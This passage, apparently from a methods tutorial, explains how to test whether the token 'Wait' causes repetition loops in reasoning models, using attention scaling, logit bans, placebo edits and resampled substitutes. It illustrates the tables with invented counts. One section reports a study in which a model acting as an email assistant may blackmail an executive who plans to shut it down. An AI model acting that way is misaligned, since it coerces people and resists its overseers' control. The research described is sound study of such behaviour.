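new *s*(*t*, *j*) = (1 − *f*) × *s*(*t*, *j*), where *j* is the target's position.

Deiseroth and colleagues call the change suppression if *f* is between 0 and 1 and amplification if *f* is negative. In their example, "fries" initially has a probability of about 18% as the next word after "Ben likes to eat burgers and". Suppressing "burgers" lowers this to less than one in a million. They set *f* to 0.9 and found that this identified important tokens better than masking them completely. They also warn that suppressing one token will often fail if other tokens carry the same information, which is a reason to scale several "Wait"s together as well as one at a time.

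The formula fails for negative scores, though, because multiplying them by 0.1 raises them. A "Wait" with a score of −2 would end up at −0.2, which makes exp *s* about six times as large, so the token meant to be suppressed would get more attention than before.

Adding a constant avoids this. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a bias *B* to the scores of all the tokens in an instruction, so that the model follows it more reliably. For a single token, this multiplies exp *s* by *M* = exp *B*. If the token had an attention weight of *a*, its new weight is

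new *a* = *M* × *a* / (1 − *a* + *M* × *a*).

A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.026 with *M* at 0.5, 0.095 at 2, 0.17 at 4 and 0.46 at 16. Setting *M* to 0 makes the weight zero, which is equivalent to masking the token. A moderate bias will barely change a head that gives "Wait" almost no weight, which is probably what an experimenter wants.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) instead sets a target share of attention. If the chosen tokens have less than that share in some head, the software adds ln(target share / current share) to their scores. With a target of 0.3, a share of 0.05 rises only to 0.24, because the softmax then rescales all the weights. This makes the strength more uniform, but it also raises attention to "Wait" in heads that normally give it little. Guardieiro and colleagues tried this method with an instruction to sound sad and the question "How do you define art?" With a target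 of 0.4, the model wrote about its sadness and never answered the question.

Two other settings can change the result without being obvious from the curve. *COMPASS* (2025) adds its bias only at the newest position at each step. For "Wait", this would strengthen the direct route from that token to the newest position, but not the information that the tokens in between had already picked up from it. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) caps the bias for safety. With the cap at 4, bias settings of 4, 8 and 10 gave identical outputs. An experimenter who forgot about such a cap could wrongly conclude that the token's effect had reached its limit.

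Some fast attention software never stores the full table of scores, so there is nothing to edit. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, get around this by changing the token's key vector:

new key = key + *g* × *P* × key.

*P* is a matrix that keeps only part of the key. The method chooses that part by comparing the keys of the same words when the prompt asks a relevant question and when it asks an irrelevant one. If *P* kept the whole key, the method would multiply the score by 1 + *g*, which is the formula in *AtMan* and has the same problem with negative scores. The change in the score depends on the query as well as on *g*, so the same *g* can boost the score strongly in one head and weakly in another. The method added about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 seconds for an earlier method that edits the attention weights.

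### Scaling the embedding

Most current models rescale each position's vector to a standard length before the first attention layer. Multiplying the embedding of "Wait" by a constant *c*, which looks like a more direct way to strengthen the token, therefore leaves that layer's query, key and value for "Wait" practically unchanged, even with *c* at 0.1 or 10.

The difference appears later, because each layer adds its output to a running vector that still has the changed length. With *c* at 10, these additions are relatively small, so later layers receive mostly the word itself and little of the context. With *c* at 0.1, they receive mostly context. At zero there is no vector to rescale, and the first layer's output changes abruptly. A small *c* therefore does not approximate removing the token, and a curve drawn against *c* may have a jump at zero that is unrelated to loops.

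Mixing two embeddings gives a more sensible scale:

embedding = (1 − *λ*) × embedding of "So" + *λ* × embedding of "Wait".

As *λ* goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the replacement to the original. The mixtures in between don't correspond to any token, so a peak or dip in the middle may only mean that the model handles unfamiliar vectors badly.

### Drawing and reading the curve

A dose-response curve plots the repetition rate against the strength of the token. Suppose the experimenter cuts the 200 traces just before the onset, as in the eviction example, and multiplies exp *s* for "Wait" by *M* in all heads and layers. The model reprocesses the later text with this change and then continues generating. As a placebo edit, the experimenter does the same to another word that opens a nearby sentence and receives about as much attention. The counts are invented, and the first and third for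 "Wait" match the earlier counts for masking and no edit.

| *M* | Loops when scaling "Wait" | Loops when scaling the placebo word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (masking) | 50 (25%) | 78 (39%) |
| 0.5 | 66 (33%) | 81 (40.5%) |
| 1 (no change) | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| 2 | 94 (47%) | 79 (39.5%) |
| 4 | 108 (54%) | 83 (41.5%) |
| 8 | 112 (56%) | 88 (44%) |
| 16 | 90 (45%) | 91 (45.5%) |

*M* is best plotted on a logarithmic axis, with the result for masking shown separately because zero has no logarithm. From 0.5 to 4, the rate for "Wait" rises by 7 percentage points with each doubling of *M*, while the rate for the placebo word hardly changes. That would be good evidence that attention to "Wait" affects looping in these traces. At 16, the two rates are almost equal, so that result provides little evidence about "Wait" in particular.

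The same 200 traces produce every point, so the points aren't independent. To get an interval for the slope, the experimenter can draw 200 traces at random with replacement, recalculate the slope, and repeat this about a thousand times.

Under greedy decoding, a single trace either loops or doesn't, so a smooth average curve doesn't mean that each trace responds smoothly. If stronger attention to "Wait" makes looping more likely, a trace might start to loop at some value of *M* and keep looping above it. The average would then rise gradually because this value differs between traces. Counting the traces that switch more than once, for example looping at 1 and 4 but not at 2, can test this explanation. If many do, the edits are probably just causing the model to generate different continuations, even if the average rises smoothly.

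A flat curve can also be misleading if the loop's next token already has a probability near 1. When testing persistence, the experimenter can instead plot that token's log-odds under teacher forcing, because log-odds can change noticeably even when the probability barely does.

High strengths need the most caution because strong interference can itself cause repetition. Guardieiro and colleagues compared attention scaling with methods that add a vector to the model's internal states. On the question about art, one such method produced fluent text at a strength of 0.4, but at 0.6 it produced a chain of phrases such as "a sense of grief that is a sense of sorrow". Attention scaling still produced readable, relevant text at *M* = 19. The researchers scored fluency and relevance at every strength, and a test of "Wait" should too, at least for outputs that don't loop.

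### Inserting more copies

Adding copies of "Wait" requires no access to the model's internals. In a single head, *n* copies with the same score and value would together have the same effect as one copy with *M* = *n*. Real copies differ because each has a different position and can attend to the ones before it.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. This is direct evidence that a "wait" in the context makes another more likely, but if the original probability was tiny, the new one can still be tiny. They report no comparison with inserting some other word and didn't measure whether the responses began to loop.

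More copies of a token don't always have more effect, and can have less. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability either directly after the copies or at the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 20 in the three models tested. At the end of the new sentence, it typically rose and then fell, averaging 0.223 after 3 copies and 0.065 after 30 in Qwen2.5-14B.

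For each word, Wang calculated the drop as

(highest probability − probability after 30 copies) / highest probability.

The average drop ranged from 0.138 to 0.733 across 13 models, and the average curve itself turned down in 12 of them. The downturn is more convincing evidence than the result Wang emphasises, which is that the average drop was clearly above zero in every model. The drop can never be negative, because the highest probability is taken over a set that includes 30 copies, so a few words that peak early are enough to make the average positive.

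In four models, Wang also replaced the 30 copies with other material. With random words, 30 copies of "table" or nothing, the noun's probability was below 0.001. With words of related meaning, it was between 0.012 and 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for the 30 copies. So the noun's probability depends heavily on the exact word. But none of these versions kept three copies and filled the remaining space with other words, so the greater length of the text might explain part of the fall in probability from 3 copies to 30.

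Attention to the block of copies rose even though the word became less likely. Between 3 and 30 copies, the whole block's share of attention increased from about 0.11 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.03 to 0.24 in OLMo-2-7B. The formula for *M* = 10 predicts 0.55 and 0.24, so the copies attracted roughly as much attention as expected.

In a test of "Wait", the probability of another "Wait" right after the inserted copies is therefore a poor substitute for the later repetition rate, because the probability could rise while the rate falls. However, Wang studied only single predictions, and it is unknown whether the same reversal occurs when a model writes freely.

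### Long runs of one token

Very long runs cause a different problem. A model asked to repeat one word many times may eventually drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the mechanism that makes the first token of a text an attention sink. In Llama-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing else to attend to, so the heads' output for it is distinctive. A few neurons in an early layer respond by greatly enlarging the token's internal vector, and later layers then attend to it strongly.

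A long run of one word can produce the same output. If a head attends equally to 10 earlier tokens and 1,000 copies of "poem", about 99% of its average comes from "poem", which is nearly what it would compute for "poem" alone. The neurons then respond to the copies as if they were first tokens. The number of copies needed varied widely:

| Model | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 450 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,000 |
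| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4,000 |

Switching off the neurons made the vectors much smaller, both for the first token and for the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the neurons cause the large vectors. The evidence that this causes the drift is weaker. Yona and colleagues held the neurons at their normal value for later tokens and show an example in which the model then repeated the word as asked, but they give no success rate. The effect also depends on the word, since repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not trigger it in Llama-2.

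In one of their examples, Llama-1 stopped repeating "poem" and began to write about the United States in the 19th century, then got stuck repeating sentences about industrialisation and population growth. An automatic rule would still count a loop, which could be misleading because the model had left the original one. A test with 1,000 copies of "Wait" might therefore reveal more about these neurons than about the few "Wait"s in an ordinary trace. It is safer to add a handful of copies, place them in separate sentences, and compare them with the same number of copies of "So".

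### Forbidding the model to write the token

All these methods change a token that the model reads. An experimenter can also prevent the model from writing "Wait" by setting the word's logit to a large negative number at every step. Two studies from 2025 did this with lists of words, and people might easily cite them as evidence that "Wait" causes loops.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe a method called NOWAIT in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected words that often opened paragraphs in QwQ-32B's reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "now" and "any". They then banned every vocabulary entry containing one of these words, except some they exempted by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"). On a set of contest problems from 2025, QwQ-32B's average output fell from 15,240 tokens to 10,548, while its accuracy changed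 from 66.67% to 68.00%. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from the outputs of larger ones, lost more than 12 percentage points of accuracy on the same problems under the ban.

Wang, Feng and colleagues did not count loops. Their average counted outputs that reached the 32,768-token limit as that length, so fewer loops could explain part of the drop in average length. If a fifth of the outputs had stopped at about 10,000 tokens instead of running to the limit, that alone would explain nearly all of the drop. But the average would have fallen by the same amount if every output had become somewhat shorter.

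Ding and colleagues used a similar ban, which they call the thinking-token penalty, on words including "wait", "hmm", "however", "but" and "okay" in their model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that failures due to excessive reflection and truncated responses fell from 86% to 37%, but don't state what these are percentages of. They are most likely percentages of the wrong answers. They can't be percentages of all responses, because the unmodified model answered at least 20.4% of the questions correctly on every test they report, so fewer than 80% of its responses failed.

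That reading makes the result much less impressive. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.2% without the ban and 77.7% with it. If the percentages apply to the wrong answers on this set, failures in the listed category fell from about 18% of all responses to 8%, but other failures rose from about 3% to 14%. The ban would mostly have replaced one kind of wrong answer with another. The category also combines excessive reflection with truncation, so its percentage isn't a repetition rate.

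Even if a ban did reduce looping, it wouldn't show that a "Wait" already in the context causes loops. If the repeated sentence is "Wait, let me check that again", the ban prevents the next exact copy whatever started the loop, even in a model that can't attend to earlier "Wait"s. The reduction might also come from the word the model writes instead. Both studies also banned many words at once, so neither can isolate the effect of "Wait".

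Combining a ban with a replacement would separate reading from writing. The experimenter could run the "Wait" and "So" versions of the invented traces again with a ban on every form of "Wait" in the new text, with these invented results:

| Word at the target position | Loops without the ban | Loops with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 (40%) | 34 (17%) |
| So | 30 (15%) | 26 (13%) |

With the ban, the difference between the two words shrinks from 25 points to 4, which could be chance. This would suggest that the first "Wait" leads to loops mainly when the model can write "Wait" again. If the difference had stayed near 25 points, the first "Wait" would be affecting the loops even without later ones.

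## When the edit itself changes the output

When "Table" replaces "Wait", the odd word may itself stop some loops, because "Table" rarely starts a reasoning step in a model's training text. This is an example of distribution shift, where the edited text differs from the text the model was trained on or would itself produce. Deleting, masking or amplifying a token can also cause a distribution shift.

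The resulting error can make the effect of "Wait" look larger or smaller than it is. An odd word can end a loop by breaking the pattern that the model was copying, so "Wait" appears to have caused a loop that it didn't. An odd input can also start a loop. If removing "Wait" prevents 30 loops and the disturbance starts 30 others, the repetition rate stays the same, and "Wait" appears harmless even though it caused 30 loops.

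### How much the method of removal matters

Much of the evidence comes from older models that classify text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (the SST-2 data set) and judging how two sentences relate logically. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

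On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeroed embeddings than with BERT's mask token in their place. Masking attention and using the mask token worked best overall. On the same reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with the tokens deleted than with attention masked.

Averaging over likely substitutes, which Kim and colleagues had proposed to fix distribution shift, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This doesn't show that averaging produces strange inputs, so it may not contradict their finding that averaging gives more sensible results than padding. Kim and colleagues mostly replaced one token at a time, so the rest of the sentence limited what could go in the gap. With 80% of a review missing, BERT can easily fill the gaps in a way that reverses the review's verdict. Accuracy would then fall because the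 meaning had changed, even if the new text looked normal.

Hase and colleagues also trained BERT models on texts with random tokens missing. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on the edited texts, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity had caused much of the original drop in accuracy, since the edited texts contained no more information than before.

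The same training also changed how important individual tokens seemed. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. Removing them lowered confidence by about 56 points in ordinary models and 32 in the specially trained ones. The training itself caused some of this gap, because it rewarded models for giving the same answer with tokens missing. Like repetition dropout, the training produces a different model from the one that looped.

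Hase and colleagues reject the usual version of the argument that a strange edit reveals nothing about causes. For a given trained model, they point out, replacing the token is undoubtedly what changed the output. The problem is that people expect the result to reflect what the model learned about the token, but a model's response to an input unlike its training data also depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. In the invented traces, replacing "Wait" with "Table" stops loops. A second model, trained on the same data from different starting weights, might loop more after the same replacement.

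### Strange inputs to a generative model

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured distribution shift more directly, using the small language model Gemma-2b. They computed how improbable each of 200 unedited film-review sentences was under the model and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceeded. Then they edited between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how many edited sentences exceeded the threshold. The results below are for the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to edit and, in the first row, three editor models.

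| Edit | Edited sentences above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Substitutes written by an editor model | 1.3% to 10.9% |
| Deletion | 19.9% to 81.4% |
| Blocking attention | 62.6% to 80.9% |
| Mask token | 93.3% to 98.5% |
| Token for unknown words | 97.3% to 99.8% |

The mask token was one of the two best options for BERT but among the worst for Gemma. This makes sense because BERT learns by filling in masked words, whereas Gemma learns to predict the next token. A removal method that works for one kind of model may therefore not work for another. The high figures for blocking attention are more worrying for tests of "Wait", since blocking attention is otherwise the cleanest way to remove a token from the middle of a trace. But blocking attention to one "Wait" among thousands of tokens is a far milder edit than blocking attention to a tenth to a half of a short sentence.

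The editing method also affected which tokens seemed to matter. Attribution methods score tokens by their importance to an answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked several of these methods by how few of the top-scoring tokens they had to edit before the answer changed. With the instruction-following model, the three editor models produced similar rankings, but the rankings from deletion, blocked attention and filler tokens agreed poorly with them and with each other. A researcher who tested attribution methods only by deleting tokens could therefore choose a different method than one who used natural substitutes.

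A second version of Gemma, fine-tuned to classify the reviews, rated at most 2.3% of the edited sentences as unusual, whatever the edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to such edits. They also cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of what normal text looks like. So the low percentage may mean only that the model has become worse at recognising unusual text.

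### Disturbances that start loops

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) shows that disturbing a language model's internal activity can start repetition as well as stop it. The paper studies neurons, which are individual units in the parts of each layer that follow the attention heads. Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons whose activity rose most "repetition neurons".

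To test whether the repetition neurons cause repetition, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 texts per model that had not become repetitive. They had the model write each text again while they added 1.0 to the activity of these neurons from the 51st token onwards. Many of the new texts became repetitive. Adding the same amount to randomly chosen neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states contribute to the problem. They plot the counts but don't give the numbers, so it is hard to tell how many texts became repetitive because of the disturbance alone.

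Without the comparison to random neurons, every new loop would have seemed to come from the repetition neurons. But adding a constant to many neurons at every step disturbs the model much more than one odd word does, so the experiment doesn't show how often an edit to the text would start a loop.

### Checking the probability of the edited text

The easiest precaution is to check whether the model assigns the edited text unusually low probability. The experimenter can use teacher forcing to calculate the average of −ln *p* over a short stretch that starts at the edited token, then do the same at similar places in unedited traces to set a threshold like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's, such as the value that only 1% of unedited stretches exceed.

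The stretch has to be short, or averaging over the rest of the trace will hide the problem. Suppose −ln *p* is 0.5 for "Wait" and 12 for "Table", and the other tokens are unaffected. Replacing "Wait" with "Table" raises the average by only 0.002 over a trace of 5,000 tokens, but by 0.575 over 20 tokens.

If the edit makes a trace exceed the threshold, the experimenter should drop that trace from every version of the experiment, including the unedited one, so that all versions contain the same problems. They should also report how many traces they dropped, because the remaining traces may come from problems where the model was less certain to write "Wait".

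An edit that accidentally duplicated a sentence would pass this check easily, because repeated text has a very high probability, but it could still push the model towards a loop. The check also provides little evidence when the trace ends at the target token, because the substitute is then the only token to score. In that case, it helps to read some of the continuations and see whether the model comments on the substitute or tries to correct it.

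### Letting the model write the substitute

A better way to avoid strange text is to use a substitute that the model would write itself at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters when the edit is to a model's own reasoning. In one scenario, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it may decide to blackmail him. They added sentences to the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. One was "Wait, let me think about this more carefully."

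The sentences came from four sources. The researchers wrote some by hand and took others from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another run. For the fourth source, they had the model continue from the point of insertion many times and picked continuations with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences changed the final decision much more than the others, reducing the blackmail rate by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence, while the effects of the other three sources clustered near zero.

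Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, to see whether the model's reasoning had responded. These are the results for the blackmail scenario:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Different model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
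| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. Sentences that the same model had written in another run did no better than handwritten ones, so the effect seems to depend on whether the sentence fits its context, not on who wrote it. However, the share of changed plans hardly differed between the sources, so these local reactions don't explain the large differences in the final decisions. In a second scenario, about whistleblowing, the gap in changed plans was somewhat larger (78.5% for handwritten sentences and 87.4% for resampled).

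Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort the influence of a model's reasoning, so a handwritten edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the edited idea doesn't matter. The resampled sentences may also have had more effect partly because their content was more specific. "But I'm not sure" could appear almost anywhere, while a sentence written for one point in the reasoning may raise a doubt about the exact plan being considered. The experiment inserted whole sentences and measured decisions, so it doesn't show how much a handwritten one-word replacement would distort a repetition rate.

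For "Wait", the equivalent is to cut the trace just before the word and sample until the model writes something else. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.92, this takes 12 or 13 draws on average. The model should also write the rest of the sentence, so it fits the new opening. The result then applies to the whole line of reasoning that "Wait" would have opened, rather than to the word alone.

The model may also return to the removed idea later. Macar and colleagues counted how many rounds of resampling it took to keep a sentence's content out of the reasoning, then measured effects using only continuations where that content never came back. This made the differences between kinds of sentence clearer in the blackmail scenario, where planning sentences had the most influence. But the same filter would be risky in a test of loops. A model stuck on a problem will probably write "Wait" again, so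 keeping only the continuations without "Wait" would select those where the model wasn't stuck. The repetition rate would fall even if the word had no effect. It is safer to count every continuation.

### Placebo edits

Even a natural edit changes what the model writes next, and some loops will disappear for that reason alone. To measure how many, the experimenter makes a placebo edit of the same kind and size to a token not suspected of causing the loop, then compares its effect with that of the edit to "Wait". The gpt-5.2 experiment similarly compared deletions of different tokens.

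In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared DRY, the sampler setting that penalises verbatim repetition, with a placebo that penalised randomly selected tokens as often as DRY intervened. They included the placebo because any interference with the sampler might disrupt loops. They measured the share of generated tokens that extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. This measure also counts harmless reuse of phrases, so it isn't the share of outputs that loop.

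| Model | No penalty | Placebo | DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.084 |
| Average | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.065 |

On average, DRY lowered the share by 0.059. The placebo lowered it by 0.003, which could easily be chance. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY works because it targets matching text, not because it disturbs the sampler. DRY's effect on repetition is well supported, since the experiment covered 16,566 outputs across all methods and DRY had a similar advantage in all three models.

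Weidmann and colleagues matched the placebo to DRY in how often it intervened, but each intervention may have made much less difference. These models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of which have almost no chance of coming next. If the placebo picked tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its penalties would rarely change the output. DRY penalises the token that would continue a repeated passage, which is often the most likely one. A stricter placebo would penalise an equally likely token at a step where nothing was repeating.

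By another measure, the placebo may not have been neutral. The average length of text without a loop was 100.1 tokens with no penalty, 88.1 with the placebo and 106.8 with DRY. DRY therefore added 6.7 tokens compared with no penalty, but 18.7 compared with the placebo. Weidmann and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so the fall to 88.1 may be due to chance. If it is real, the placebo's disturbance made loops start earlier, and comparing DRY only with no penalty would understate the effect of its targeting.

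The same design works for edits to text, but the placebo edit has to match the real one more closely. It should replace the same number of tokens at a similar distance from the onset, and its substitute should be about as probable in context as "So" is where it replaces "Wait". The original words should also have similar probabilities, because replacing a word the model was almost certain to write is a bigger disturbance than replacing a word that had likely alternatives.

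### A placebo edit in the invented traces

The target edit still replaces "Wait" with "So". For the placebo, the experimenter cuts the same trace right after the first word of the next sentence, for example "The" or "Then", and replaces that word with "So" too. Both edits therefore introduce the same word in the same role. If "So" itself prevents some loops, it should have that effect in both versions.

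The placebo comes after "Wait" because an earlier edit would make the model write a new continuation, which might not contain that "Wait". It also has to come before the onset, because changing a token at the onset can break the repeated sentence directly. This puts the placebo slightly closer to the onset than "Wait" is, which is hard to avoid. Suppose that all 200 traces have a suitable sentence.

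Under greedy decoding, the unedited text gives the same 80 loops from either cut, apart from rounding differences. With the placebo, 24 of these loops stop and 6 of the other 120 traces start to loop, so 62 traces loop in total.

| Version | Loops in 200 traces | Repetition rate | Drop from unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 40% | |
| Placebo edit | 62 | 31% | 9 points |
| "Wait" replaced with "So" | 30 | 15% | 25 points |

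Changing a word that isn't suspected of causing the repetition produces more than a third of the drop. This is unlikely to be chance, since 30 coin tosses would split 24 to 6 or more unevenly only about once in 700 tries. The remaining 16 points of the drop are specific to "Wait".

To get an interval for the 16 points, the experimenter compares the two edited versions of each trace directly. Suppose 42 traces loop only with the placebo edit and 10 loop only with "Wait" replaced. The paired formula used for the original comparison then gives a standard error of

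√(52 − 32²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.034,

so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 23 points. The evidence that "Wait" matters is still strong, but the likely effect is smaller than the original interval of 18 to 32 points suggested.

The 16 points always correctly measure the difference between these two edits. To treat them as the effect of "Wait", we must assume that both edits disturb the model equally and that the effect of the disturbance simply adds to the effect of losing the token. We must also assume that the placebo word has no influence on looping beyond the disturbance that any edit would cause.

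The effects might instead multiply, with the disturbance stopping a fixed proportion of whatever loops would otherwise occur. The disturbance lowers the rate from 40% to 31%, so losing "Wait" must multiply it by 15/31, or about 0.48, to reach the observed 15%. Without any disturbance, losing "Wait" would then lower the rate from 40% to about 19%, an effect of 21 points instead of 16. We can't tell from the data which version is right, so all three repetition rates are worth reporting, not just the difference.

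A placebo can also show that an effect is larger than it looks. If the placebo had raised the repetition rate from 40% to 45%, the same subtraction would give "Wait" an effect of 30 points. In that case, the disturbance from editing would have started some loops, masking part of the benefit of removing the word.

One placebo is a weak control, because the chosen word could matter as much as Bigelow and colleagues' parenthesis did. The experimenter could repeat the test for 19 other words that often open sentences and rank all 20, including "Wait", by the size of the drop each causes. If "Wait" were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop. With 200 traces per word, this takes another 3,800 greedy continuations, fewer than testing one replacement with 20 sampled continuations of each version.

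### Editing both versions

Testing some claims requires larger edits, which are hard to match with a placebo. If the suspected cause is expressing doubt rather than the word "Wait", the experimenter may need another language model to rewrite the whole sentence without the doubt. That model might also correct the grammar or shorten the sentence, and either change could affect looping.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by editing both versions. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give better ones. To find out whether a reward model favours some attribute, such as positive sentiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite a text without the attribute and then rewrite the result to put it back. For a text that had the attribute to begin with,

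effect = (score after the second rewrite) − (score after the first rewrite).

The formula compares two texts edited by GPT-4o and leaves out the original. If GPT-4o makes the same accidental changes each time, they cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this in a case where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the errors but not on the first letter. One review scored −7.6 with its errors. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

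Over the whole data set, the error from a single rewrite grew as Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, while the error from the double rewrite stayed near zero. This is convincing for typing errors, but they are an easy case because GPT-4o corrects them whichever attribute it changes. The proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. A model that made sentences longer whenever it added doubt, but didn't shorten them when it removed doubt, would violate the first assumption. The second is less plausible for loops than for scores, because a repetition rate already near zero has little room to fall.

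To test whether expressing doubt makes a model loop, an experimenter might replace "Wait, that is wrong." with "So that is right." to remove the doubt, and with "Wait, that is incorrect." to keep it. The experimenter would let the model continue from both rewrites and compare how often it loops. The difference in repetition rate between the original sentence and the second rewrite would show how much the rewriting itself affects repetition.

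When an edit simply replaces one token, double editing is useful only for finding faults in the procedure, because changing "So" back to "Wait" restores the original text exactly. The tokens may differ from the ones the model produced, even where the words are the same, if the software edits the text and then splits it into tokens again. If taking "Wait" out and putting it back with the same software moves the repetition rate away from 40%, the procedure is changing something besides the word.

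## What the result does and does not show

A test can find no effect for a token that does contribute to repetition, most simply because there is too little data. Suppose that in a separate set of 200 invented traces, replacing "Wait" stops 15 loops and starts 13. The estimated effect is 1 percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 6, so "Wait" could add as many as 6 loops per hundred outputs.

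More data won't help if something else in the context has the same effect as the token. For example, in an invented trace with two "Wait"s before the repetition starts, the experimenter replaces each "Wait" with "So", first separately and then together.

| First word | Second word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | Loops |
| So | Wait | Loops |
| Wait | So | Loops |
| So | So | Does not loop |

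If the loop needs at least one of two words, but not both, someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. "Wait" could be redundant in this way with "Hmm", or with a whole sentence such as "I must have made a mistake." The experimenter will discover this only by changing the redundant parts together. If the test edit changes two words, the placebo edit should also change two.

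Other layers can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how language models recall facts. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, another layer changed its own contribution and partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to compensate. The paper also reports that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely next token. If an edit reduced the score of the loop's next token, those layers might lower it less, which would hide part of the edit's effect.

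These experiments removed layers, not tokens, so they don't show how much a model compensates for the loss of one "Wait". Compensation also doesn't make the measured repetition rate wrong. If the model loops just as often without "Wait", then "Wait" wasn't necessary for the loops, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

### Sharing the credit

When two copies are redundant, the Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the credit between them. The experimenter starts from the text with both copies replaced and puts them back one at a time. Each copy gets credit for the rise in the repetition rate when it returns, averaged over both possible orders:

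share of the first copy = ½ × [*v*(first) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(second)],

where *v* is the repetition rate with only the named copies in place. In the trace above, *v* is 0 with neither copy and 1 otherwise, so each copy gets a share of ½.

The same calculation works for rates over many traces. Suppose the repetition rate is 40% with both copies, 38% with only the first, 36% with only the second and 20% with neither (all invented). Replacing just the first copy lowers the rate by 4 points and replacing just the second lowers it by 2, which leaves most of the 20-point joint effect unexplained. The Shapley shares are

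first copy: ½ × (38 − 20) + ½ × (40 − 36) = 11 points,

second copy: ½ × (36 − 20) + ½ × (40 − 38) = 9 points,

and they add up to 20.

But the shares don't show how the copies combine to cause the loop. If the loop needed both "Wait"s, so that replacing either one stopped it, each copy would again get ½. It is therefore better to report the four rates along with the shares. The shares also depend on which tokens the experimenter includes. If a "Hmm" in the same trace could substitute for either "Wait", each of the three would get a third. The number of versions doubles with every token, so testing ten tokens takes 1,024 versions of each trace. With that many tokens, experimenters usually average over a random sample of orders.

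### Inserting the token where the model did not loop

Loops can have other causes even when replacing "Wait" has a large effect. In the original invented data, replacing it stopped 56 of the 80 loops (70%). Rewording the problem might stop 70 of the same 80 (88%). These percentages add up to more than 100% because many loops would need both the word and the original wording of the problem. So even if "Wait" causes 70% of the loops, other causes aren't limited to the remaining 30%.

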